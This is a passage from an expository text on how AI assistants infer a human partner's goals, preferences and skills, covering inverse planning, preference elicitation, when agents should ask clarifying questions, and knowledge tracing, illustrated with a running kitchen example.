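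The helper's high confidence after seeing one pot of soup depends on there having been eggs in the fridge and on the helper having only two ideas about what the cook might value. A real system would consider many sets of weights and many choices, but the arithmetic would be the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a short history of the field in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The first methods, in 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers then mostly moved to a version of the Boltzmann rule called noisy rationality, which allows for mistakes.

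Some ambiguity remains even when the person makes no unusual mistakes. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of dinners stays the same. Ambiguity is more troublesome in a kitchen where the quickest dish is also the least wasteful, because no choice made there can show whether the cook cares about speed or waste. To find out, the agent needs to watch the cook somewhere the two goals favour different dishes.

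### Partners who plan badly

People often make mistakes that don't look like random slips. A cook who chops everything and only then finds that the pot is dirty has planned two steps ahead instead of three. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the randomness in the planning instead of in each action. In their model, a person looks ahead through a limited number of possible situations, picks a promising one, follows a partial plan towards it until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then plans again. The limit varies at random, with medium-length searches more common than very short or very long ones.

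The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the person moves, it extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move, and drops the weakest. It sometimes brings back a dropped goal if the person seems to be approaching it. This saves a lot of computation. In a maze with doors, keys and gems, the method took 3.3 seconds to set up, while a standard version of inverse reinforcement learning took 55 minutes because it had to work out in advance what to do for every goal from many positions.

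The maze shows why the type of mistake matters. An agent wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one run, the agent picked up a key, set off, and then went back for another key it needed. A model with Boltzmann noise treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly common accident, so it still rated the wrong gem most likely after the agent turned round. In the planning model, the turn suggested that the agent had noticed a gap in its plan, so the estimate switched to the right gem. In another run, the agent used its only key on a door that brought it closer to the blue gem and got stuck. The planning model still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem.

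Such failures are common in kitchens. A cook who eats the last carrot while the water heats may still have wanted carrot soup. Some earlier methods assume that a person can always reach their goal, so they can't usefully infer what the cook wanted once the carrot is gone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two models' guesses with those of eight people who watched ten runs, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The planning model's correlation with the human guesses was 0.89, against 0.51 for the Boltzmann noise model. Eight people is a very small sample, and onlookers can also be wrong about a goal. But the researchers also tested the method on plans made by five real people whose goals they knew. Three quarters of the way through, its best guess was correct 79% of the time in the maze, with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building puzzle with five.

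The model accounts for only one kind of mistake. To account for mistakes caused by a lack of skill or knowledge, it would need to estimate what the partner can do. The method also needs a finite list of final goals, whereas real goals serve other goals. The cook wants an omelette because they want dinner, and would probably accept scrambled eggs.

### Letting a language model fill in the gaps

All of these methods need someone to list the possible goals and describe the kitchen in a form a planner can use. In the earlier example, the helper couldn't infer that the cook was making pancakes because pancakes weren't on its list. LLMs are trained on text that covers many everyday goals, including making pancakes, so researchers have used them to propose the hypotheses, estimate the probabilities, or both.

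*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in automating this work. Earlier combinations of LLMs and inverse planning, from 2023 and 2024, usually needed a person to choose which mental states to include. Given a story and a question about someone's state of mind, AutoToM uses an LLM to extract what an observer could see and propose the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question. The LLM then suggests a few possible values for each state and estimates each probability in the chain, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal would be to act as this person did. The system combines these estimates with ordinary Bayesian arithmetic. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or looks one step further back in the story, and tries again.

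In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then sneaks in and nibbles them, and Kavya starts arranging a bouquet with those roses. The system had to judge whether she believes they are fresh. Its initial model included what she might have seen but not what she did, and it put the probability at 50%. The system then added her goal and her action to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the action shows that Kavya thinks they are fresh.

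AutoToM decides when to stop by calculating a score, which is the certainty of the answer minus a small penalty for each mental state in the model. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so the system will stop at a model that is confident but wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes leaves out a mental state that matters, and that the LLM's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. The omelette and the salad are similar in this way, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73 for a trip to the fridge. They also found that using the whole story every time lowered accuracy and took more computation. Irrelevant evidence does no harm in exact Bayesian reasoning, so the irrelevant details must have made the LLM's estimates worse. Even so, the structure helped. AutoToM averaged 81% on five benchmarks, while GPT-4o, the LLM it uses, averaged 63% on its own.

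*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a person and a robot building something together. Each sees the target from a different side, so the robot has to infer the person's view of it. For every candidate goal, an LLM predicts what the person would plausibly do, given how the construction looks from where they stand. The LLM then compares these predictions with what the person has done so far to give the robot a probability for each goal. The LLM's judgement of how well the actions match replaces the Boltzmann rule, so the method uses no β or count of steps. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does this for preferences, with an LLM that generates the hypotheses, weighs the possible actions under each and updates after every action.

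*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) predicts a person's actions from their mental states. Its opening example is the Maxi false-belief story, with a mug in place of the chocolate. In its system, MENTIS, an LLM describes the physical scene and everyone's mental states, then restricts that description to what the person whose action it is predicting could know. MENTIS simulates the outcome of each action the person might take and scores it, partly on whether someone with those beliefs and goals would take that action. Removing the mental states made predictions worse for all eight LLMs tested, most of all in scenes between people.

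This is a forward model of the kind inverse planning needs, not inverse planning itself. A designer could in principle run one once for each candidate goal. The weakest part was simulating how an action changes the scene and the people in it. That is a bad sign for relying on an LLM for the likelihoods, because a goal's likelihood depends on what the person expects to happen next.

It seems sensible for the kitchen helper to divide the work between an LLM and a planner. The LLM can propose dishes the person might be making, such as pancakes, but it lacks details of this particular kitchen, such as how far away the fridge is. A planner with a map of the room can then calculate how well each dish explains the person's path.

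### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Vegetables rot in the cook's fridge every week. The cook may not mind waste and be planning dinner well, or may hate waste and keep forgetting what is in there. Both explanations predict the same shopping and the same dinners, but the helper should act differently in each case, because a forgetful cook would welcome a reminder and an indifferent one would find it annoying.

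Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's goals are not identifiable from behaviour alone, meaning that no amount of behavioural evidence could single out one answer. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, so every pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer can't help.

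In the most extreme example, cooks with opposite goals behave the same way. The cook who wants an omelette with as little walking as possible usually chooses the shorter route, and starts at the fridge with a probability of 0.88. So does a cook who wants to walk as far as possible but usually chooses the option they like least. This second cook reverses the signs of both Q and β in the Boltzmann rule, which cancel because the rule uses only their product.

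Nobody would believe this about a real cook, but the paper's surprising result is that preferring the simpler explanation (Occam's razor), the natural way to exclude it, doesn't work. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair, and the reversed cook needs little more than two extra minus signs. Other absurd pairs, such as a person whose only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing, need a program about as short as possible.

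A believable account is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is supported by arguments but not proven, and any measure of length depends somewhat on the programming language. Even if it is false, the reversed explanation of the cook is a problem, because a helper that took it seriously might do the opposite of what the cook wants.

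The reply is that observers can make assumptions when they infer values. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few minimal ones would be enough to infer values from data. Requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out the reversed cook. Other researchers have inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness or giving too much weight to the present. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar assumption with their limited planner, attributing bad plans to a search that stopped too soon.

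Evidence from other situations can also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which she wants by learning how she reached her decision, or by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But the second test works only if the observer already assumes a good deal about how people like Alice behave.

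The same applies to the vegetables. The helper could ask about the carrots, or mention them for a few weeks and see whether the cook starts using them, which would suggest that the cook had been forgetting them. Either way it needs an assumption, such as that people who say they hate waste usually do. These assumptions are modest, and a designer can't learn anything about people without them.

The main danger is an unchecked wrong assumption, because more data will then make the helper's conclusion worse. If the helper allows only for random slips, but the cook forgets the vegetables every week, the helper will treat each rotten carrot as new evidence that the cook doesn't care and become steadily more certain of something false. A safer design includes "forgetful" and "indifferent" as separate hypotheses from the start and never lets the probability of either fall to zero.

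### Showing and doing

An observer also has to assume something about why the person is acting, because people behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use the example of cooking a chicken. A cook washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but when teaching a beginner, they also make sure the beginner sees them do it.

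Their model of a teacher is built on top of inverse planning. An ordinary person chooses a path according to how well it serves their goal. A teacher chooses a path according to how strongly it would convince an observer, who is doing inverse planning, of the right goal:

P(path shown | reward) ∝ P(reward inferred | path)^α

The exponent α sets how hard the teacher tries to be clear.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals could be reached by routes that made the destination obvious early or by routes that stayed ambiguous until the last moment. Over three trials for each of these goals, the teachers took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. They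 did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost them points. People who were simply doing the task took efficient routes. Those teaching wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth across boundaries. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

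A teacher can look clumsy to an observer that assumes they are only doing the task. Ho and colleagues fitted the ordinary Boltzmann model to both groups for each of eight arrangements of safe and dangerous tiles. The teachers came out as noisier (a lower β) in four arrangements, and the groups did not differ in the other four. But the teaching model described the teachers' behaviour better than any amount of random noise did, so they were not being careless. A helper that sets β from a demonstration may therefore underestimate the cook's reliability, and then pay too little attention to what the cook does on ordinary evenings.

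The mismatch isn't always harmful. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that people are only doing the task, but it learned the true rewards better from the teachers' coloured-tile paths than from the paths of people who were only doing the task. The teachers' exaggerations were informative even though the algorithm didn't recognise them as teaching. The study left open whether an algorithm that did recognise them would learn even more.

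Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is probably worse than the reverse. Suppose a cook in a hurry takes a red onion because it is the nearest one. If the helper treats this as a lesson, it will conclude that red onions matter, and perhaps that white ones are wrong, since a careful teacher with no preference would have shown both. The helper can often tell from the cook's words whether it is a lesson, because people tend to say "watch this" when they are teaching but not when they are rushing.

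## Asking the partner: what to ask, when, and how far to trust the answer

After the cook's trip to the fridge, the helper gave soup a probability of 0.07, an omelette 0.51 and a salad 0.42. It could keep watching, or it could ask "What are you making?" Asking takes two seconds, and the answer may be something that wasn't on the helper's list, such as pancakes.

### Instructions and stated preferences

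An instruction such as "get the big pot out" names an action and leaves the listener to work out the reason. People keep instructions short because they rely on what the listener can see. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) sorts unclear instructions using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. Incomplete instructions leave out something the listener needs, and ambiguous ones have more than one reasonable meaning. In one of the paper's scenarios, a person walks up to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" The gem the person seems to want is behind both that door and a yellow one beyond it, so a good assistant brings both keys.

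Saad and colleagues gave 20 scenarios, 12 of them with unclear instructions, to 52 people and several LLMs. Given some worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, did about as well as the people. An agent can therefore use the situation to fill many gaps in its instructions without asking.

A stated preference such as "I like cold drinks" may hold for years, whereas "Get the big pot out" applies only tonight. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about such preferences and turns their answers into a list of rules. One user's answer about drinks with a meal, "Cold, always", is easy to apply. The same user's "Healthier when possible" is harder, because the answer leaves unclear how much taste or time the user would give up for health.

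### Choices and ratings

A choice between two options gets at such trade-offs. The usual way to interpret one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Earlier, watching the cook choose soup over an omelette made the helper 96% sure that the cook minds waste. Asking "Soup or an omelette?" and hearing "soup" would make the helper just as sure without taking an evening, provided the cook answers the way they would act.

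The cook's predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so comparisons can't show whether the cook loves both dishes or merely tolerates them. The differences add up, which lets the helper predict answers to questions it hasn't asked. If soup beats the omelette by 0.5 and the omelette beats a salad by 1, then soup beats the salad by 1.5, and the model predicts that the cook will choose soup over salad 82% of the time. The model doesn't fit people whose preferences go round in a circle.

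A rating shows how much someone wants a thing, but people use scales differently. One cook's 4 out of 5 may be another's 5, so comparing a cook's ratings with each other is safer than comparing them with anyone else's. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an LLM to offer levels such as 1 to 5, to note what the user said in support of each preference, and to leave out anything the user has no strong preference about. The last instruction is sensible because someone who has never thought about the matter may pick 3 on a five-point scale.

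The best kind of question also changes during a conversation. A user study of recommendation systems in *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people mostly preferred questions about attributes at first and about particular items once their preferences were clearer. A helper might therefore first ask "Something hot or something light?" and only later ask whether the person wants leek or lentil soup.

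### Interviews run by a language model

An interviewer can mix all these forms and follow up on the answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether an LLM could do this. For instance, someone who enjoys tennis articles might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve, and a follow-up question would show which.

The study had 388 participants and used GPT-4, then a leading model. Each participant spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences in online articles, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 prompted some of them with open questions, yes-or-no questions or test cases it made up. Others wrote a paragraph with no help, and some in the article group labelled existing news stories. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict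 their judgements from what they had said. Methods scored higher if they led GPT-4 to give more probability to each person's actual answers, and to do so sooner.

The interviews generally improved GPT-4's predictions over knowing nothing about the person, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only on the made-up test cases. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs on all three topics, but with 20 to 30 people per method on most topics, the researchers couldn't confirm the difference for the moral question. Participants generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less so, which is relevant to Rich's old objection that people dislike answering questions before they can start their task.

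GPT-4 chose its questions with only a prompt to ask informative ones. Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could use explicit measures of uncertainty, and some from 2026 do. *VISTA* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over a user's values and asks the survey question expected to reveal most about the answers it needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question would add little. In the drinks system, the LLM judges when it has enough information. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026), an LLM conducts the conversation and a Bayesian method chooses the questions. In tests with simulated investors, it recommended better investment portfolios after a few questions than LLMs working alone.

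### An instruction is evidence

Even a precise instruction can leave out something important. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she wants to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Because she has only grass and dirt in mind, her function contains no penalty for lava. If the robot encounters lava and takes the function literally, it drives straight in.

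Their solution is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that people tend to write functions that work well in the situations they are thinking about:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the stated one in those situations)

The robot combines this with a prior to get a probability for each possible true reward. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same routes on Alice's lava-free maps, so her leaving lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

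Suppose the cook gives the helper the reward function from earlier: taste − 0.1 × minutes − 2 × portions wasted. Tonight the cook is in a hurry, so the weight on minutes doubles, which gives soup −2 and the omelette 0. But one guest is allergic to eggs. The cook wrote the function for evenings when nobody had an allergy, so including a penalty for harming a guest would have made no difference. If the helper already thought there was a 10% chance of a 100-point penalty, the function gives it no reason to change that estimate. The omelette's expected reward is then 0.1 × −100 = −10, and soup is the better choice.

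In simulations with a computer-generated Alice, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than literal ones. Both kinds did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots, and its labels made it harder for the others to work out what Alice might have meant. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. Because the robots planned for the worst plausible reward, they would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give that example, expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to fixing this, which in the kitchen means asking whether the guest can eat eggs.

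### How answers go wrong

**Things left unsaid.** *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to play 44 people and rewrite web tasks in each person's words. The agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. Of the cases that lost points, 17% lost them only because the simulated user never mentioned something, with 23% for simulated older users and 6% for experts. In 60% of cases, however, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned and still got it wrong. Real people may leave out different things. An omission usually shows up partway through the work, when two ways of continuing both fit what the partner said.

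**Poor access to one's own reasons.** In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with whatever reason seems plausible.

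Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the test was unfair, because a shopper sees only their own choice, while the researchers could find the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are thinking during a task much better than they can explain their behaviour later. So asking the cook "What are you looking for?" while they are at the fridge is better than asking "Why do you always make soup?"

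An agent can recognise a report of this kind when it conflicts with the person's later choices. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

**Preferences formed by the question.** A cook who has never thought about anchovies may form an opinion only when the helper asks. An answer that changes with the wording or the order of the options is a sign of this. To check whether GPT-4's interviews had this effect, Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people it had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph instead. The two groups answered much alike, which suggests that the five-minute interviews had little such effect, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

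The wish to look good can distort people's answers about themselves. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people about their habits with AI, and 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves. During the experiment, participants opened a source for fewer than half of the AI's responses. They may be more careful in daily life than in a paid study, but a self-description that is more flattering than the recorded behaviour is the usual sign of this distortion. Questions about particular events leave less room for it. "What happened to last week's carrots?" will probably get a more accurate answer than "Do you waste food?"

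**Deliberate misstatement.** Mirsky and colleagues warn that people dealing with someone's assistant may misrepresent their constraints to get a better arrangement. Suppose three housemates want dinner at six, seven and nine, and the helper takes the average, 7:20. The one who prefers nine can move dinner to 8:20 by claiming to want midnight. If the helper takes the middle answer instead, dinner is at seven whether that housemate says nine or midnight. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using rules like this, under which nobody gains by lying, to reduce the need to catch liars. Such rules work only if their assumptions hold, in this case that each housemate wants dinner as close as possible to one favourite time.

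### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile if the agent expects to gain more from acting on the answer than it loses by asking. Say the helper earns 10 points for preparing for the right dish and 0 otherwise. If it acts now, it should prepare for an omelette, which earns 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 points on average. If the cook always answers correctly, the helper can ask "What are you making?" and then earn 10 points, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 4.9 points.

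The helper can compare questions in the same way:

| Question, if the cook always answers correctly | Expected points | Worth asking if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 5.1 | – |
| "Is it soup?" | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| "Is it an omelette?" | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| "What are you making?" | 10 | 4.9 |

"Is it soup?" is a poor question because the answer will probably be no, and the helper would then prepare for an omelette, as it would have done without asking. Asking whether the omelette will have cheese would tell the helper something new, but the question is still worthless because the helper needs the same frying pan either way.

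Now suppose the cook's answer is right 80% of the time, and wrong answers are split evenly between the other two dishes. If the cook says "omelette", the probability of an omelette rises to 89%. If the cook says "soup", the probability of soup rises only to 38%, with the omelette at 34% and the salad at 28%, because soup seemed so unlikely beforehand. Soup is still the best guess, so the helper should follow the cook's answer whatever it is. The helper will then be right 80% of the time and earn 8.0 points on average, so the question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is less than 2.9 points. If the cook's answers were right only 78% of the time, the helper should prepare for an omelette even when the cook says "soup".

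Asking is more useful when mistakes do more harm. If preparing for the wrong dish loses 10 points instead of earning 0, acting now earns only 0.2 points on average, and a fully reliable answer would add 9.8.

The agent can also wait, since the cook may soon reach for the eggs or the lettuce and so answer the question. If waiting would lose 1 point through delay, asking is better only if it would lose less than 1 point.

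The hard part is measuring the burden of a question, which includes the delay and the cook's irritation. This burden also depends on the person. A small study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) suggested that people's responses to a system's questions varied more between users than between tasks. A helper should probably start by assuming a moderate burden and adjust that estimate when the cook shows irritation, for example by sighing.

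### Do LLM agents ask when they should?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took database and programming tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. An agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about those details. The table shows how often the agents succeeded at least once in three attempts, what share of the missing details they asked about, and what share of their questions were relevant.

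| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Missing details asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
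| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

Success fell so far partly because an agent needed every missing detail to complete a task. If it has a 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently of the others, it will notice all four only 14% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, but later studies find similar problems.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In three harnesses, agents asked a question in only about 9% to 11% of the unclear runs on average, compared with 27% in the fourth. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model did.

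Missing rules were the most dangerous gap. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing rules, about as many as with full instructions, and broke a missing rule every time. An agent with no goal can tell that something is wrong, but instructions that lack a prohibition look complete, as Alice's maps did without lava. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the benefit of asking from runs with full instructions. By that estimate, answering the questions the agents asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing.

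Agents also seem to give little weight to the harm a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that they asked more often when it was unclear which target an instruction referred to, but not when the action could do more damage. The kitchen calculation suggests that they should ask more in that case too. The paper's explanation is that only a missing target gives the agent a question it can easily put into words.

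Asking can help agents a great deal. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 software projects on real freelance jobs and told agents to question a simulated client before starting. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects with no questions, 49% after asking and 75% with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions. Agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask would probably gain less.

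The two programming studies also suggest that an agent should ask about obvious gaps at the start and expect to find others once it is working. In the real conversations behind the freelance projects, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. But in Trinh and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details in a database task when it could explore the database, and only 11% when it could read the task but not explore.

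When agents do ask, they often miss what the user left out. Only 24% of the 609 questions they asked in *PersonaCUABench* were about an omitted requirement. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help with the rewritten requests, where its score went from 0.434 to 0.421. With the original instructions for tasks such as booking or sending an email, having to ask lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated users responded with new constraints. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which used the original instructions and gave no credit for obeying the new constraints.

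Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask better questions isn't enough. In their experiments, prompted models either asked for clarification on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore train a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026), another trained system, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones.

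### What a question does to the person

Asking people questions also changes how they treat the assistant's response. Zheng and colleagues had participants use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. In one, the assistant had asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves and followed their answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

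People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were more satisfied, and they accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision they had discussed, accepting 60% of responses with a mistake there and 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

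They also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% against 61%, which is reasonable because the assistant had fitted those to their preferences. The design can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a better-suited response. In practice the two come together, so a cook who has just told the helper how they like their omelette is probably less likely to check the date on the eggs.

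## Estimating what the partner knows and can do

A failed omelette looks much like scrambled eggs, so the helper can't judge which dish the cook wanted without some idea of how good the cook is at omelettes.

Suppose a helper sees a cook put eggs in a pan and assigns a 70% probability to the cook wanting an omelette and 30% to scrambled eggs. A cook who has mastered omelettes breaks one 10% of the time, and a cook who hasn't breaks one 80% of the time. Scrambled eggs always break up. The helper then sees the eggs break up. If it assumes mastery, the probability that the cook wanted an omelette falls to 0.07 / 0.37 = 19%. If it assumes no mastery, the probability is 0.56 / 0.86 = 65%. If it assigns a 40% probability to mastery and treats skill and goal as independent, the probability is 55%.

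A helper that assumes everyone is an expert will infer the wrong preferences from a beginner's actions. Lowering β, the reliability setting in the Boltzmann rule, is a poor fix because it treats a person as less reliable at every task, and a cook who breaks omelettes may make excellent soup.

### Mistaken beliefs about how a system works

People also fail because they are wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built this into goal inference. They kept the Boltzmann rule but changed how to work out the value of an action:

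Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the outcomes s′ that the person expects

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. R is the reward for that step, V is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count. The usual method averages over what would really happen.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could search for the version of the game's physics in which the players' moves would have made the most sense. The version that fit best was slower than the real game. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and they crashed often.

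The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where the player expected each key press to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The players may have known how fast the game was but been unable to plan at that speed. Reddy and colleagues accept that this could produce the same behaviour. The assistant helps in both cases, but explaining the physics would help only players who were mistaken about it.

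In a simulation, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method learned the wrong rewards from a user who had mixed up the direction keys. It learned accurate rewards once it had an estimate of the mix-up. The estimate required several tasks with known goals, because with only one task, a belief that every key leads straight to the target can explain any move the user makes. Inferring beliefs and goals together was usually too difficult, which is the identifiability problem again.

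A cook used to slow electric rings might turn a new induction hob to full, go off to chop carrots and burn the onions. The helper could quietly turn the heat down to what the cook expects. That saves dinner, but the cook still doesn't understand the hob, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that success on a task can hide a lasting misconception. Anna Rafferty and colleagues instead inferred students' mistaken beliefs in educational games and used them to give personalised hints.

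### Asking people how good they are

The helper could ask the cook. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59% of the time.

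Self-ratings did better under some conditions:

| Better condition | Correlation | Worse condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill | 0.28 | Rating general ability | 0.18 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Complex task | 0.20 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Objective test | 0.30 | Another person's judgement | 0.22 |

These differences are only suggestive, because Zell and Krizan didn't test them for significance and the figures for familiarity and complexity come from two meta-analyses each. But specific questions also did better in *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014), where people's performance on creative tasks was related to their self-ratings on those tasks but not to their general confidence in their creativity. It is therefore better to ask "Can you turn an omelette?" than "Are you a good cook?"

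The correlation was highest for language skills, at 0.63, and lowest for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's signals, at 0.09. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of the gap, since people rarely find out whether they correctly judged who was lying. The language figure may be too high, as *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers more than 68,500 people, found a correlation of 0.466. Cooks get quick feedback on omelettes, so their self-ratings may also be more accurate than average.

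A correlation between people's self-rated and actual skill can't show whether they overrate themselves, because it would be perfect even if every cook rated themselves exactly two points too high.

### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs often estimate a skill from a student's answers instead, using a method called knowledge tracing that Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1994. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill as either mastered or not, and needs four numbers. For the cook's omelettes, they might be:

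- **Prior mastery**, the probability that the cook already has the skill: 0.4.
- **Slip**, the probability of failing despite having it: 0.1.
- **Guess**, the probability of succeeding without it: 0.2.
- **Learning**, the probability of picking up the skill during the attempt: 0.1.

The cook turns an omelette successfully. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cook had already mastered it, and a second step allows for learning:

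P(mastered, given success) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

P(mastered now) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

The chance that the next omelette succeeds is then 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2 = 74%. If it does, the helper's estimate of mastery rises to 0.95. If it breaks, the estimate falls to 0.37, slightly below its starting value of 0.4.

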